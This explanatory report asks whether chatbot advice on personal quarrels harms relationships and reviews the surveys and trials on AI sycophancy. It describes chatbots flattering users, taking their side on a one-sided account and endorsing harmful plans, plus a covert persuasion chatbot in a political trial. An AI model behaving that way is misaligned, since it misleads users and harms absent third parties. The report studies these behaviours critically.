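# Measuring whether chatbot advice harms relationships: lessons from the teen social media debate

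## What is the question, and why compare chatbots with social media?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer questions in ordinary language, and many people now ask them what to do about a quarrel with a partner, relative or friend. AI conflict advice is what the chatbot says in reply. Nobody yet knows whether such advice, given to millions of people, makes relationships across a society better or worse. Psychologists have spent more than a decade on a similar question about teenagers and social media, and they still disagree. Their dispute is relevant because researchers who study chatbots now face the same choices about surveys, measures and experiments.

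Suppose a woman's partner misses dinner with her parents for the second time. Late that night she tells a chatbot that he forgot, he shrugged, and he always does this. The chatbot replies that her anger makes sense and his behaviour shows a lack of respect. She asks whether she should stay with her sister for a while, and it agrees that some distance sounds healthy. She packs a bag. Her partner had written the wrong date in his diary, but he does not know that she asked anyone and never gets to give his side.

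The couple is fictional, but Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has found the same pattern in real conversations. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude sometimes agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account. This is social sycophancy, a model's tendency to affirm the user's actions, views or self-image more than the facts warrant. An automated grader found it in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% of all conversations seeking personal guidance.

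Lindsey Hall, a writer in Texas, discovered that her boyfriend had been complaining about their relationship to ChatGPT and had written there that he was not proud of her, according to The Next Web's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming the uninvited third person in people's relationships* (2026). She said it felt like dating him and a robot. In the same article, Keven Cotton, who works for a theatre company in Washington, said ChatGPT helped him see how he and his wife might have misread each other in a disagreement, though he credited therapy with teaching him to use it well. Neither story shows how common such experiences are, or how either couple would have fared without the chatbot.

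The question concerns a population-level effect, the difference between outcomes in a society with AI conflict advice and outcomes in the same society without it. The outcome of concern is relational harm, meaning a lasting worsening of a relationship, or of a person's ability to keep one, taking into account the perspective of everyone in it. Only one of the two societies exists, so researchers have to construct a stand-in for the other, and most arguments about method are about how good that stand-in is.

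In a society without chatbots, people would still ask a sister, a colleague or an internet forum for advice, or ask nobody at all. A sister, like a chatbot, hears only one side, and she may well take it. A chatbot that rarely flatters could still do harm if it replaces a patient counsellor, while one that often flatters could do some good if it replaces a friend who always says "leave him". Anthropic found that 22% of people who sought guidance mentioned other sources of support, but its researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom the user would otherwise have asked.

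A narrower and easier question is whether a flattering chatbot does more damage than a frank one. Most of the experimental work compares the two, including a three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) that *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes as a notable exception among the few studies of AI and social relationships. A firm needs the answer to decide how to train its next model, but that answer does not settle whether people would be better off without chatbot advice.

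### The statistical ideas behind the dispute

A correlation measures how closely two measurements move together. It ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 means the two have no straight-line relationship. If people who consult chatbots about their partners are less happy with those partners, the correlation between consulting and happiness is negative. The advice could be harming relationships, but it could equally be that people seek advice because their relationships are already unhappy, or that something else, such as losing a job, both harms relationships and leads people to seek advice.

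Confounding is the distortion that arises when another factor influences both the exposure (contact with the technology being studied) and the outcome. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 couples, 200 are in serious trouble. One partner consults a chatbot in half of the troubled couples and in a tenth of the rest. The advice has no effect, so 30% of troubled couples and 5% of the others split up within a year whether or not they use a chatbot. Then 34 of the 180 couples with a chatbot user split up (19%), compared with 66 of the other 820 (8%). Couples with a chatbot user break up more than twice as often, even though the advice doesn't affect them. This is confounding by need, a false appearance of harm that arises because people already in trouble are more likely to seek advice.

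A randomised trial deals with the problem by assigning each couple to one of two groups at random. With enough couples, the troubled ones will be spread about evenly between the groups, as will every other trait, including those nobody thought to measure. Any later difference between the groups comes from the treatment or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how big a difference luck alone would plausibly produce.

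In both trials and surveys, researchers must choose which outcome to report and how to analyse it. Suppose a questionnaire contains twenty measures of relationship quality and none of them has really changed. At the usual threshold, which gives a false positive one time in twenty, the researchers should still expect about one "finding". Preregistration guards against this by having researchers publish their hypotheses, measures and planned analysis before they see the data, so that readers can tell which results were predicted and which may have turned up by chance.

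The dispute over teenagers also turned on size, and for that a common yardstick helps. A standard deviation (SD) describes how much people ordinarily vary on a measure. If couples rate their relationship out of 100, with an average of 70 and an SD of 15, then about two-thirds of them fall between 55 and 85 when the scores follow the usual bell shape. A difference in SD units is the difference between two group averages divided by the SD:

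(average with exposure − average without exposure) ÷ SD

On a scale with a standard deviation (SD) of 15, a drop from 70 to 67 is 0.2 SD. Using SDs lets researchers compare results from a seven-point loneliness scale with results from a hundred-point satisfaction scale, but it does not show whether the drop matters to anyone.

Averages can also mislead. An average loss of 0.05 SD could mean that every couple loses that much, which is less than one point on that scale, and probably nobody would notice. It could also mean that one couple in twenty loses a full SD, or 15 points, and the rest lose nothing, which would leave many people miserable. Gains and losses can also cancel, so a technology that mends some relationships and wrecks others in equal measure has an average effect of zero.

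### How many people ask

The best recent estimate for the United States comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 49% of adults use chatbots and that a fifth of those users, or 10% of all adults (roughly 27 million people), turn to them for emotional support or advice. One in five adults under 30 do so (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

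Other surveys give higher numbers, largely because their questions are different. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll from April 2026, 25% of respondents said they had ever used AI to "get advice on a personal matter". That wording includes people who tried it once two years ago, and it covers worries about a job or a mortgage. Pew's wording is about what people do now and puts emotional support first. The samples also differ. YouGov polls people who signed up to its panel, and only about 700 of them answered this question because each respondent saw 15 of the 23 tasks.

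Neither question mentions conflict. The nearest match is in *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), a survey that YouGov carried out for Elon University in May. Rainie and Husser classed 27% of online American adults as social or emotional users of AI, and 53% of that group agreed that they turn to AI when they need advice on handling difficult situations with other people. That is about 14% of online adults, not counting anyone outside the group who does the same. Social or emotional use was slightly more common among people aged 30 to 49 (38%) than among those under 30 (36%).

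Set beside these figures, the usage data look puzzling. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, classified a large sample of conversations from the service's consumer plans. Only 1.9% of messages fell under relationships and personal reflection, as co-author David Deming explains in *ChatGPT really does offer mundane …*. Deming used the number to rebut a magazine's claim that therapy and companionship had become the leading use of generative AI, and as a rebuttal it works. It is a poor guide to how many people seek such advice, because it counts messages. The two quantities are linked as follows:

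share of messages on a topic = share of users who raise it × (messages each of them spends on it ÷ messages an average user sends)

If 1,000 users each send 100 messages in a month and 1.9% of those messages concern relationships, that makes 1,900 messages. They could come from 190 people who sent ten each, which is 19% of users, or from 19 people who talked about nothing else, which is fewer than 2%. Pew's finding that a fifth of American chatbot users seek emotional support or advice fits the first case far better, though it covers only one country and includes every brand of chatbot.

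Volume matters as well. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users at the time of the study, and United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts their messages at more than 2.5 billion a day. 1.9% of that is about 48 million messages a day. A single exchange on the night of a quarrel may also affect a person more than a year of asking for recipes.

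The classification could make the number too low or too high. According to Deming, a model sorted each message into exactly one of 24 topics, with up to ten earlier messages for context. A request to make an angry text to a brother sound calmer could easily be counted as editing, but the relationships category also includes private reflection that involves no dispute. Anthropic used a narrower definition and counted conversations rather than messages. People asked for personal guidance in 6% of about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026, and 12% of those were mainly about relationships, or 0.7% of the total.

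The 1.9% is also more than a year old. Work messages were still falling as a share of consumer ChatGPT use at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026), so the share of personal messages overall was growing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) now provides regularly updated usage figures, but still breaks topics down by messages. The share of people who raised a dispute at least once in a given month would be the useful number for the population question.

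When Pew asked chatbot users how the tools affected their relationships with other people, 72% said they neither helped nor hurt, 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt. Gottfried and colleagues give a margin of error of 2.2 points for this group, so the shares reporting help and harm are about equal. The question covered all uses of chatbots, not just advice, and Pew asked the users but not their partners.

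### The quarrel over teenagers and social media

In 2011, 28% of American high-school students told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that they had felt persistently sad or hopeless during the past year. By 2021 the share had risen to 42%, and among girls it had risen from 36% to 57%. The pandemic explains part of the increase after 2019, but the overall share had already reached 37% that year.

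Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, noticed that the trend turned upwards around the time most Americans came to own a smartphone, and linked the two in her 2017 book *iGen*. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, extended the case in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). They point to the timing, similar trends in several other countries, the steeper rise among girls, and surveys in which the heaviest users of social media are the most depressed. They also suggest mechanisms, such as lost sleep and less time with friends in person. Haidt also argues that once a class has moved its social life online, a girl who stays off the apps loses out too, because less happens offline.

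Amy Orben of Cambridge, Andrew Przybylski of Oxford and Candice Odgers of the University of California, Irvine, doubt that the evidence supports such a strong claim. Orben and Przybylski reanalysed large surveys in 2019 and found a real but tiny link between technology use and lower well-being. Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature*, argued that where studies do find a link over time, it often runs the other way, with troubled teenagers using social media more or differently. She added that many other things changed in those years, so a graph of two rising lines cannot show which of them was responsible. None of the three claims that social media is harmless to everyone. Orben's later work with British data suggested that people are more sensitive to it at some ages than others, and that these ages differ between girls and boys.

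Each side has a point the other cannot easily dismiss. Twenge and Haidt rely heavily on a coincidence in time, which is weak evidence of cause. But a small correlation between heavy use and distress does not refute Haidt's claim about groups, because a survey that compares heavy users with light users in the same year will miss any harm they share. Researchers have never resolved how to get from individual comparisons to a population-level effect, and the same problem arises with chatbots.

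Later reviews have not settled the argument. *Will restricting the age of access to social media reduce mental illness in Australian youth?* describes a decade of inconclusive and sometimes contradictory findings, in which reviewers report small to moderate associations and warn against treating them as causal. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a survey of five years of studies, reaches a similar conclusion about causal claims, yet it also calls certain design features inherently harmful. These two positions are hard to reconcile as claims about average effects, but easier to reconcile for particular harms. For example, it is clear without statistical analysis that sexual blackmail hurts the teenager who suffers it.

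### The warning from Oxford

In *From Social Media to Artificial Intelligence*, published in *The Lancet Child & Adolescent Health*, Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues (2025) argue that research on AI and young people will inherit the weaknesses of research on social media unless researchers address them from the start. They began with the reviews that had drawn the most attention and appraised 25 of them in an appendix. The first entry, for example, is a widely shared review of social media and LGBTQIA+ youth that rested on 26 studies, 15 of them qualitative. Qualitative studies can describe what young people go through online but cannot measure the size of an effect.

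One complaint about the social media research is that findings conflict, and few studies follow the same people over time or use designs that can identify a cause. Another is that researchers too often treated social media as an isolated cause of poor mental health, regardless of what a teenager did there or what else was going on in her life. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers advocate for comprehensive framework to study AI's impact* summarises the remedies as causal designs, closer attention to which exposures and outcomes matter, and studies that do not assume from the start that AI is a problem. Przybylski, a co-author, warned there that without such lessons "in ten years we could be back to square one".

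The point about exposure applies especially to conflict advice. "Screen time" counted a video call with a grandmother and an evening of strangers' insults as the same thing. "AI use" would be an even worse measure, because if about 2% of messages concern relationships, a survey question about how often people use a chatbot mostly measures homework, emails and searches for facts, and any effect of conflict advice will be too diluted to detect.

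The paper comes from one side of the old dispute. *From social media to artificial intelligence* refers in its abstract to a "misunderstanding of social media harms", a view Przybylski has long held and Haidt rejects. Haidt would probably draw a different lesson from the same history, that scientists argued over effect sizes while a generation grew up. The paper is also about young people's mental health, so applying it to adults and their relationships goes beyond its original scope. Its advice on method holds despite both reservations. A well-defined exposure is equally useful whether one expects chatbots to do great harm or none.

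### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Chatbots resemble social media mostly in the circumstances researchers face when studying them. Both spread faster than anyone could study them. In the United States, 18% of adults had used ChatGPT in July 2023, and 44% were using it by February 2026. People choose how much to use both technologies, so comparisons between heavy and light users are confounded. The outcomes have many causes and take years to develop, and the companies hold the usage records. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), by researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, lists limited access to ethically obtained interaction data among the reasons the effects of chatbots on well-being are hard to study.

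The first difference is privacy. Much social media activity happens in front of other people, so friends, parents and academics can see at least some of it, while conversations with a chatbot are private. In June 2026, 13% of American adults said they had told a chatbot a problem or secret that they had told no one else, and 9% said they had hidden how much they use AI from a partner or relative, according to YouGov's *One in five American adults under 30 say they have had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot*. A researcher who asks people about their partner's chatbot use will therefore often get an honest but wrong answer.

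Yet chatbot researchers could be much better off than their predecessors, because a private conversation with a chatbot leaves a complete transcript. Studies of social media relied for years on teenagers' guesses at how many hours they spent online. A chatbot's log contains the user's account of the quarrel, the advice and any pushback. Anthropic could therefore report that users pushed back in 21% of relationship conversations, against an average of 15% in other domains, and that Claude was sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back. The log doesn't include the other person's version of the quarrel or what happened after the conversation.

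Chatbots can also change during a study. Social media companies adjusted their feeds all the time, but a new model can alter the character of the advice in a day, and users may not notice. In tests on difficult conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 gave sycophantic answers about relationships half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. A two-year study of "chatbot advice" might therefore average over several models that give quite different advice. However, a sudden change also lets researchers compare the periods before and after it.

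The largest difference is that conflict advice always concerns a third person, who did not agree to the conversation and may never hear of it. Social media can also hurt bystanders, such as the targets of online bullying, but the argument about teenagers was chiefly about what the apps did to their users. The effect of one person's use on another is called a spillover. In a school, it can spread through hundreds of pupils in ways that nobody can trace. In a quarrel, it first affects one identifiable person, whom researchers could in principle find and ask. They would have good reason to ask, because the woman who packed her bag might report a week later that she felt calmer and better understood, and a study that questioned only her would record the advice as a success.

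## What have experiments shown about AI advice on personal conflicts?

The main experiments on AI conflict advice are limited because they questioned only the person who used the chatbot. The best known found that a single flattering conversation left people more certain they were right and less willing to make amends. Later trials ran for days or weeks, and one used a fairer comparison. These trials found smaller effects, and none on several outcomes.

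### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how sycophantic chatbots are. They sent three sets of prompts to 11 language models, the systems that write a chatbot's replies. The first set held 3,027 open-ended requests for advice. The second held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. In every post used, readers had voted that the writer was at fault. The third set held 6,560 statements about harmful behaviour, such as a plan to lie about having sent some documents.

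Their measure, the action endorsement rate, is a simple fraction:

replies that explicitly endorse the user's action ÷ (replies that explicitly endorse it + replies that explicitly do not)

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sorted the replies, and two trained students checked a sample. On the open-ended requests, the affirmation rate was 39% for replies written by people (popular Reddit comments and professional columnists' answers) and averaged 87% for the models, a gap of 48 percentage points. The widely quoted figure that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do is also best read as percentage points, because the models' rate was more than double the human rate.

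Most replies took no clear stand, and the researchers left those out of the fraction because their annotators could not reliably tell tacit approval from neutrality. Leaving them out raises the fraction considerably. The last column here instead divides the endorsements by all replies, using the preprint's counts for the open-ended requests (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025).

| Who replied | Endorsed | Did not endorse | No clear stand | Endorsement rate | Endorsed, as share of all replies |
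|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 369 | 574 | 2,046 | 39% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 1,186 | 119 | 1,711 | 91% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 577 | 55 | 2,349 | 91% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 552 | 151 | 2,315 | 79% | 18% |
| Mistral-7B | 331 | 98 | 2,587 | 77% | 11% |

Counted this way, GPT-5 still sided with users about three times as often as people did, while Mistral-7B did so slightly less often than people. Most of the 11 models remain above the human figure. The typical reply avoided the issue, though, so readers may misread "87%" as meaning that a chatbot endorses nearly everything. Anthropic's figure for Claude, sycophancy in 25% of relationship conversations, looks much lower partly because it is a percentage of all those conversations, including the ones where Claude took no side.

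On the Reddit quarrels, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero, but only because the researchers chose posts where Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault. Tossing a coin would have given a figure of about 50% on the same posts. The result therefore shows that models often disagree with Reddit users, and flattery is only one possible reason. The models endorsed the harmful statements 47% of the time on average, ranging from 22% for Qwen to 71% for DeepSeek.

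Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University objected to the human baseline in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the experiments establish that affirming replies affect what users then intend to do. But in passages quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), Meng argues that highly rated online comments may be a poor guide to real social life, where people flatter each other too. Meng also warns that a less sycophantic chatbot might seem less empathetic and put people off using it.

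In their reply to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, the researchers concede that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point". They defend theirs by arguing that many users expect a chatbot to be a neutral outsider, and they report that judgments from paid online workers showed the same pattern. They say it is an open question whether close friends would side with the user more or less than strangers do.

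Meng's objection doesn't affect the experiments on users, since those compare one chatbot with another. It matters a lot for the population-level effect, though, because that depends on whose advice the chatbot replaces. The woman who packed her bag might otherwise have phoned her sister, whose advice could differ from that of Reddit users.

The rates are also getting old. Cheng and colleagues tested the models between March and August 2025, and the newest was GPT-5. Companies have since replaced these models, and a single replacement can change sycophancy a lot, as the drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 shows. The 49% figure should not be applied to the chatbots of late 2026 unless someone repeats the test on them, which would take little work because the prompts are public.

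### What one conversation changes

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from Reddit. In one dilemma, a man told his parents at a family Christmas that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his sister-in-law had a miscarriage. Participants read a reply saying either that they were in the wrong or that they were not, then rated how right they had been on a seven-point scale. They also rated their willingness to repair the relationship, which combined three statements about apologising, doing something to make things better, and changing something about themselves.

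In the first experiment, with 804 people, the flattering reply raised participants' belief that they were right by 2.07 points and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34 points. In the second, with 801 people, the changes were 1.55 and 1.04 points. Neither using a warm, chatty tone nor labeling the reply as human-written detectably changed these effects. The flattering reply had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective.

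The third experiment comes closest to ordinary use. The researchers asked 800 people to recall a real conflict of their own and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who used the sycophantic version believed more strongly that they were right, by 1.03 points (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.26, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data). They were also less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.49 points (0.22 to 0.75). Calculated from these intervals, and assuming groups of equal size, the differences are roughly 0.6 and 0.25 standard deviations. Both effects are less than half as large as in the first experiment. People seem harder to sway about their own conflicts than about ones they only read about, although the experiments differed in other ways too.

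The transcripts suggest one reason for the effect. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot raised the other person's point of view in fewer than a tenth of its replies, much less often than the other version did. Users did not seem to notice. In written comments, 7% of those who used the sycophantic chatbot described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% in the other group. Users of the sycophantic chatbot also trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

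The experiment's weak point is that it compared the approving chatbot with one instructed to regard the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so it cannot show whether approval or disapproval changed people's views. Average belief in being right was about 5.2 with the approving chatbot and 4.2 with the disapproving one. A neutral chatbot might have left people at 5.1, which would mean disapproval caused nearly all of the difference, or at 4.3, which would mean flattery did. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

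The researchers also did not establish who was at fault in the live chats. They asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, such as leaving a sibling off a party list. Some participants may have been in the right. In those cases, the approving chatbot gave good advice, and the disapproving one talked people into apologizing when they were not at fault.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot. Because language models tend to agree with users, the researchers produced each reply in two steps. One call to the model wrote a reply with no instruction to take sides, and a second call removed any remaining praise or validation. In an extra preregistered study with 1,099 participants, they compared this chatbot with a sycophantic one after a single conversation about a conflict. The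 sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

This null result deserves as much attention as the striking findings in *Science*, but it has received far less because it appears in a footnote. If the researchers split the sample evenly between two chatbots, they had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17 SD, which is smaller than either effect in the live chats. They also had no obvious motive to play down sycophancy, since Cheng and Lee co-wrote both papers.

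Two differences between the studies could plausibly explain the discrepancy. First, the live chats compared flattery with disapproval, while the other trial compared it with neutrality. If disapproval caused most of the effect in the live chats, the other trial should find little. Second, the studies asked different questions. A woman can feel surer that she was right to be angry without blaming her partner more, and she can understand why he forgot dinner and still refuse to apologise. Repeating the live chats with a third, neutral chatbot and both sets of questions would show which explanation is correct. Until then, the evidence shows only that flattery makes people less willing to repair a relationship than advice that tells them they were wrong.

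Sycophantic chatbots did have some effects when compared with neutral ones. In another of their studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 592 people to discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic or neutral chatbot and then imagine talking it over with someone close. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 SD). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26 SD). Both differences were larger when the confidant was a friend or relative than when it was a romantic partner. Feeling that she has talked enough could be good or bad for someone who is quarrelling with her partner, depending on whether the friend she might otherwise have called would have calmed her down.

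### Whether people act on the advice

Almost all of these outcomes are feelings and intentions. The *Science* paper's closest measure of behaviour is a message that participants wrote, but did not send, to the other person in an imagined dilemma. Of those who had read the disapproving reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has better evidence on whether people act on chatbot advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 people in Britain to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's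 advice.

The 75.6% figure is widely quoted, usually without mentioning that 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some of the 75.6% therefore reflects how readily people say yes to such a question, or how easy it is to act on a modest suggestion. The difference of 16 percentage points is still considerable. Among people who had talked about relationships, 70.5% reported following the advice, compared with 73.0% for health and 64.8% for careers, but neither differed significantly from relationships. People also followed high-stakes advice about as often as trivial advice.

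The researchers rated how sycophantic each conversation was and found no overall link between sycophancy and following the advice. When they analyzed the parts of sycophancy separately, more flattery was associated with more compliance, but they had not planned that analysis or randomly varied the amount of flattery.

These results don't show how the advice affected anyone's relationship. A man who said he followed it might have apologised to his brother or stopped answering his brother's calls. The advice was probably also safer than usual, because an automated filter replaced any reply that looked harmful before the participant saw it. Even without the filter, fewer than 1% of participants would have seen such a reply.

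### What happens over days and weeks

Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had disappeared by the follow-up. The main results do not report well-being separately for relationship problems, so a benefit or harm limited to those conversations might not show up in the average.

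The longest trial of sycophancy itself is the main study by Ibrahim and colleagues, which randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each on a topic they picked from a list of 16. In each topic the user was doing something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the trial covers much more than personal conflicts. The researchers chose these topics because flattery could do the most harm there, so the effects may be larger than in everyday use.

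The researchers named four main outcomes in advance, and only one differed between the groups. People who used the sycophantic chatbot came closer than the neutral group to treating it as the equal of friends and family for personal advice (0.19 SD). Compared with the neutral group, they felt no less understood by other people, showed no less intellectual humility and did not rate themselves any higher relative to the average person.

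The finding in the paper's title comes from another measure, which the researchers had registered as exploratory. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.20 SD. The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others. Exploratory results are more likely than main results to be flukes, but this one remained statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

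Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery raises the standard by which people judge each other. Participants in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by the people in their lives than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this difference statistically accounted for about 40% of the fall in satisfaction. That evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers could randomly assign the chatbot but not how understood people felt. The explanation does fit the null result on blame, since people might come to find their friends a little disappointing without blaming them more in a particular dispute.

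The article does not report how satisfaction in the flattered group compared with satisfaction among people who had no chatbot, which is the trial's most important contrast for the population question. The no-chatbot group completed only the first and last surveys, and the published result compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. If people without a chatbot had averaged about 5.5, like the flattered group, then the neutral chatbot would have raised satisfaction slightly and the flattering one would have had no effect. If they had averaged 5.7, the flattering chatbot would have lowered satisfaction. The published difference of 0.19 points is consistent with both cases. A deactivation experiment also compares use with non-use, but it does so by paying randomly chosen users to stop using a technology for a time.

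A trial at Google DeepMind has the same gap. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, on topics such as setting boundaries and repairing a strained friendship. The trial tested whether personalisation makes a difference. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and the third group's started afresh every day.

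Personalisation didn't affect how close people felt to the chatbot, how much they regretted sharing or how intimate they thought the conversations had been. Repeated conversations mattered more, and people in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot and found it more useful as the week went on.

After the five days, people whose chatbot had no information about them, or only summaries of past conversations, were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than they had been at the start. Akbulut and colleagues did not see this fall in the questionnaire group. The questionnaire group was clearly more comfortable asking experts than the group without personalisation (0.29 SD), but the difference for friends was not statistically significant after correction. The researchers speculate that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine and so competes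 less with human advisers, but this idea rests on one comparison among many.

The fall itself is harder to interpret, because everyone in the trial used a chatbot. Five days of thinking about strained friendships might make anyone warier of asking a friend for help, even without a chatbot. During the two-day pilot, the researchers also noticed the model escalating the emotional content of some conversations, so they rewrote its instructions before the trial began. This was responsible, but it means they tested the chatbot after removing a fault that could matter a good deal during a quarrel.

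### Whether one conversation predicts the long run

The most careful comparison of a single conversation with months of ordinary use comes from politics. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot they had built. One version covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change the person's mind shifted it by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

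Part of the explanation is that the covert message often never arrived. Even after the researchers added news stories and suggested topics to create openings, 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it. The average effect on a group is roughly:

average effect = extra share of people who receive the message × effect on those who receive it

Being in the covert group raised the share of people who received the intended argument by 51 percentage points, so an average effect of 0.034 SD across the group corresponds to about 0.07 SD among those the argument reached. This is still far below 0.36 SD. Covert conversations had a median of 54 words mentioning the policy, compared with 212 in open ones. People who had more openings for the message heard it more often, but their opinions changed no more than other people's.

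Dividing the results on conflict advice by ten would be a mistake, because a user who asks about a quarrel has raised the subject herself and may discuss it for half an hour, which is closer to the open conversation than the covert one. The chatbot in the political trial also argued against what people thought, whereas a sycophantic one tells them what they already half believe. Other differences could make the effect smaller, since most people have firmer views about their partner than about basic income, and a partner can answer back. The formula still applies, so an effect measured in people whom researchers told to discuss a conflict has to be multiplied by how often people do so unprompted, and by how often the reply then flatters them.

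In a side experiment within the same trial, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinion moved by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD of that remained three weeks later. In the three-week sycophancy trial, the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and lasted throughout, while in the British trial the dip in mood had gone by the follow-up. A survey taken minutes after a conversation cannot show which effects will last.

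Unlike a change in political opinion, a brief change of mind during a quarrel can affect someone's life for years, for example if it leads them to move out that evening. The researchers could not observe this in the live chats reported in *Science*, because participants discussed past conflicts. At the end of the session, the researchers also told every participant that they had assigned the chatbot's stance in advance and that it was not a real judgment. They were ethically obliged to do this, but it meant that they could not have learned much by asking participants a month later whether they had apologised.

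## What counts as harm to a relationship, and how can it be measured?

Suppose the woman who packed her bag never goes back. A study that counted separations would record this as harm, perhaps rightly, since the quarrel began with a wrong date in a diary. But if her partner hit her when he was angry, the separation would be a gain. The study would also count a couple who stay together in silent resentment as a success.

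*Should ChatGPT Write Your Breakup Text?* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews research showing that break-ups are often followed by depression and lower self-esteem, but that leaving an unhappy relationship can also relieve stress. In the same research, people could name five positive changes on average after a break-up. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that domestic violence fell by roughly 30% after many American states let one spouse end a marriage without the other's consent. Some of the violence probably stopped because the marriages ended, and some spouses may have behaved better because their partners could now leave. A technology that made leaving easier could likewise increase separations and reduce harm.

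Leaving a violent partner can be dangerous, so the quality of the advice matters even when the decision is right. *I'm Thinking of Ending Things* (Ungless and Sastry, 2026) examined English-language conversations about break-ups in two existing sets of chat logs. It concluded that the advice put people at risk, particularly those trying to leave a violent partner. But chat logs end with the conversation, so they rarely show whether anyone came to harm.

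### Six outcomes to keep apart

Relational harm concerns everyone in the relationship and has to last to count, so no single measure captures it. The table lists six possible measures, with rough judgments about how soon bad advice could affect each one.

| Outcome | Who can report it | How soon it could change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair attempts, such as apologising or asking to talk | Both people, though the other person may not notice an attempt | Hours | Whether an apology was due, and whether it worked |
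| Conflict frequency | Both people, ideally in a daily diary | Days to weeks | Arguments that someone is too frightened or resigned to start |
| Satisfaction | Each person, about their own feelings | Weeks to months | Danger, and changes in what people expect |
| Safety | Each person, in private | Minutes | Whatever people are afraid to disclose |
| Separation | Either person, or a court if they are married | One night to several years | Whether either person is better off |
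| Seeking support from others | The user, and the friends or relatives they might have asked | Days to weeks | Whether those people would have given good advice |

Repair attempts come closest to what the experiments measured, and researchers could ask about them a day or two after a quarrel. More attempts aren't always better, because someone with a bullying partner may apologise every evening, and a chatbot that persuaded her to stop would lower her score on this measure. Researchers should therefore also ask both people whether they have talked the quarrel through and whether it feels settled.

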